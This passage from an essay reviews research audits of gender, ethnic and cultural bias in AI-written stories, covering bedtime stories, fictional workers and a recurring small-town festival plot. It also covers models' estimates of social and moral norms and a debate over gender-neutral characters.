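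Other audits of fictional workers give different results. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of only about 2 percent between male and female characters across 25 occupations, but larger gaps by ethnicity. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), which covered invented worker profiles in 41 occupations, found that women were modestly over-represented on average, but men were over-represented as truck drivers and electricians. Compared with the US workforce, white workers were under-represented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic and Asian workers were over-represented. A model that simply reproduced the demographics of American novelists, who are overwhelmingly white, would probably make more of its workers white.

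### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Other audits compare how stories describe girls and boys. For *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) collected 5,531 bedtime stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral, using requests such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." Some requests also gave the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. The stories mentioned the main character's appearance 55 percent more often for girls than for boys. "Flower" and "garden" were more common in stories for daughters, and "wisdom" and "dragon" in stories for sons. People annotated only 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o annotated the rest, including some it had written.

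In a larger audit, *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) found smaller differences in the same direction. They analyzed 62,873 very short bedtime stories from 16 models. They matched each request for a daughter's story with a request for a son's story that had the same storyteller and family background, then counted words from standard lists.

| Type of language | Stories for sons compared with stories for daughters |
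|---|---|
| Assertiveness | +18.9% |
| Ability | +13.0% |
| Agency (acting and achieving) | +8.5% |
| Morality | +1.7% |
| Family | −3.7% |
| Communion (caring and belonging) | −6.7% |
| Sociability | −14.4% |

Agency words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per thousand. In a 150-word story, that is one extra word every two or three stories, too few for a parent to notice. But the balance between agency and communion shifted toward agency for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories, although the shift was uncertain in one of them.

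The word counts cover every character in a story, so an assertive word in a son's story may describe, for example, a dragon. Human reviewers who compared 50 pairs of stories agreed with one another fairly consistently, but their judgments matched the word counts better for some qualities than for others.

### One plot for 236 countries

Nationality affects the scenery of AI-written stories more than their plots. Rettberg and Wigers asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, using short prompts that asked only for a "potential" Norwegian story, Angolan story and so on. The 11,800 stories included fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but most had the same plot, in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organizing a community event. In one story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their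 smartphones have forgotten the old dances, so the heroine arranges a festival.

This plot endorses the norm that people should return to their roots and settle their differences. It is hard to say whose norm this is. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the model applies American plots everywhere, and they note that Hallmark's television films were formulaic long before AI. Yet romance is almost absent from the stories, although it is the largest genre in BookCorpus and a staple of Hallmark films. Rettberg and Wigers point out that post-training teaches models to avoid violence, extremism and sexual content, which are central to many novels. A model trained this way may write about festivals instead.

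The researchers used software to analyze the whole collection and closely read mainly the stories for four nationalities. They tested one inexpensive model with one short prompt. A more detailed prompt would probably produce more varied plots, though many users will type something equally short.

Rooein and colleagues found that stories for non-Western children emphasized heritage, tradition and family far more than stories for Western children. When the parent was described as Middle Eastern, 76 percent of the stories took place in a desert. Even after the researchers removed words such as "girl" and "boy", a simple program could use the text to classify the family's country as developed or developing with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Some of this is what the parents asked for, since a father who mentions that he is Egyptian may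 want an Egyptian story. But many children in Egypt live in cities, and he may not want every story set in a desert.

Readers from a culture can spot errors that word counts miss. For *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 regions of India marked mistakes about their own cultures in stories by six models. The models consistently got social norms and practices wrong, among other things. The errors were worse for less well-known regions and in stories written in Indian languages. Yet when the researchers turned the same mistakes into factual questions, the models' answers were surprisingly accurate. A model can apparently contain the facts about a custom and still fail to use them in a story, so adding more Indian text to its training data might not be enough to fix the stories.

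### From stories to judgments

Researchers can also ask models about norms directly. Eriksson and colleagues compared four models' estimates with ratings from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as laughing or flirting, were in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated the average rating in a given society.

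All four underestimated the differences between societies to a similar degree, putting them at 43 to 49 percent of their surveyed size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.23 to 0.33.

The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. This fits the argument that storytellers leave out the ordinary, but travel guides and news reports also cover public kissing more than newspaper reading.

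When the researchers left out the society's name, the models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four, and the United States ranked second in the other. Those answers were not especially close to what Americans in the survey had said, so the models' default norms resemble their own estimates of American norms more than surveyed American opinion.

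Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. None of them reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in either English or Arabic. The survey was not nationally representative, and on average 70 percent of each society's respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

Models also rate the seriousness of moral violations differently from Americans. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. The scenarios came from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty, such as laughing at an amputee, as more serious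 than the Americans did. They rated disloyalty and disobedience, such as a girl taking the car after her curfew, as less serious. For almost every developer, larger and newer models were further from the American average.

Models from the same developer tended to give similar answers, which would make sense if post-training had shaped them, but Kirgis says the study cannot show at which stage the differences arose. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models, including base and post-trained versions. They found that the base models already represented the moral foundations as distinct patterns of activity, and that post-training altered some of these patterns. When the researchers strengthened a pattern, the model's moral judgments shifted in the expected direction. Pretraining apparently supplies moral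 categories, and post-training changes how a model uses them.

### How much of this comes from fiction

None of these audits can show that a model's norms come from fiction. Yu and colleagues came closest to finding a source, but they traced moral concepts only to pretraining as a whole.

Some results, such as the shortage of female bears and the attention to girls' looks, resemble children's books. They may also have other sources, since people say "he" about bears in conversation and comment on girls' looks in many kinds of writing. Other results, such as the missing romance and the surplus of women in most jobs, look unlike the fiction that models are known to have trained on. Those are more likely to come from post-training or from non-fiction, but this shouldn't be assumed, because Gadhia and colleagues could not explain their result from the fine-tuning data.

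Two experiments would help separate the effects of post-training from those of fiction. Researchers could first have the base version of OLMo 3 finish the animal stories, using a suitably adapted prompt. If it wrote two or three male animals for every female one and far fewer neutral ones than the post-trained version, post-training would be the likely cause of the extra neutrality. They could then train small models with and without children's stories, as Roland and So did with novels, and give them the same task. Only the second experiment could show that fiction was responsible for the male bears.

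### The dispute over neutrality

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording can hide bias without removing it. A developer who saw that 57 percent of animals had no gender might think the problem was solved, even though 95 percent of the rest were male. They also think visibility matters to children who want to see characters like themselves and to children who need to imagine others. Calling a talking pig "it" may make the pig seem less like a person. They recommend training models to distribute genders more evenly and include some characters of ambiguous gender.

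Readers may also undo a story's gender neutrality. In *The Three Bears Are All Boys*, a 1987 study that The Pudding cites, mothers reading picture books to their children usually referred to characters of unstated gender as male. If parents still do this, they may turn "the bear" into a boy when they read a story aloud.

A reasonable argument for neutral language is that the prompt does not mention the animal's gender, so a model that writes "the bear" adds no assumption, and any child can identify with the character. Finkley and colleagues accept that neutral language is sometimes desirable and can respect people who are neither men nor women, but they object to using it by default in every ambiguous case.

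The paper's own figures also complicate the claim that neutrality makes the bias worse. OLMo 3, the most neutral model, had the lowest ratio of male to female animals and the smallest percentage-point gap between them. GPT-5.1 and Gemini, the least neutral, had ratios ten times as high. Mistral is the exception, since it was very neutral and wrote almost no female characters. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but these six do not show that more neutrality means fewer female characters. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a high share of neutral characters does not indicate whether the rest are balanced between male and female.

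Muthukumarana and colleagues defend a different kind of neutrality, toward the listener. They hold that when a parent has not mentioned a child's interests, changing "daughter" to "son" should not systematically restrict the roles and activities in the story. This is compatible with Finkley and colleagues' proposal, because a model could write as many stories about female bears as about male bears and offer all of them to every child.

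Someone would still have to decide how many characters should be non-binary or ambiguous. An even distribution could also overcorrect, as Chen and colleagues fear has already happened with women at work. It would not determine what the characters do, since a model could make half its bears female and still have every female bear stay home and clean.
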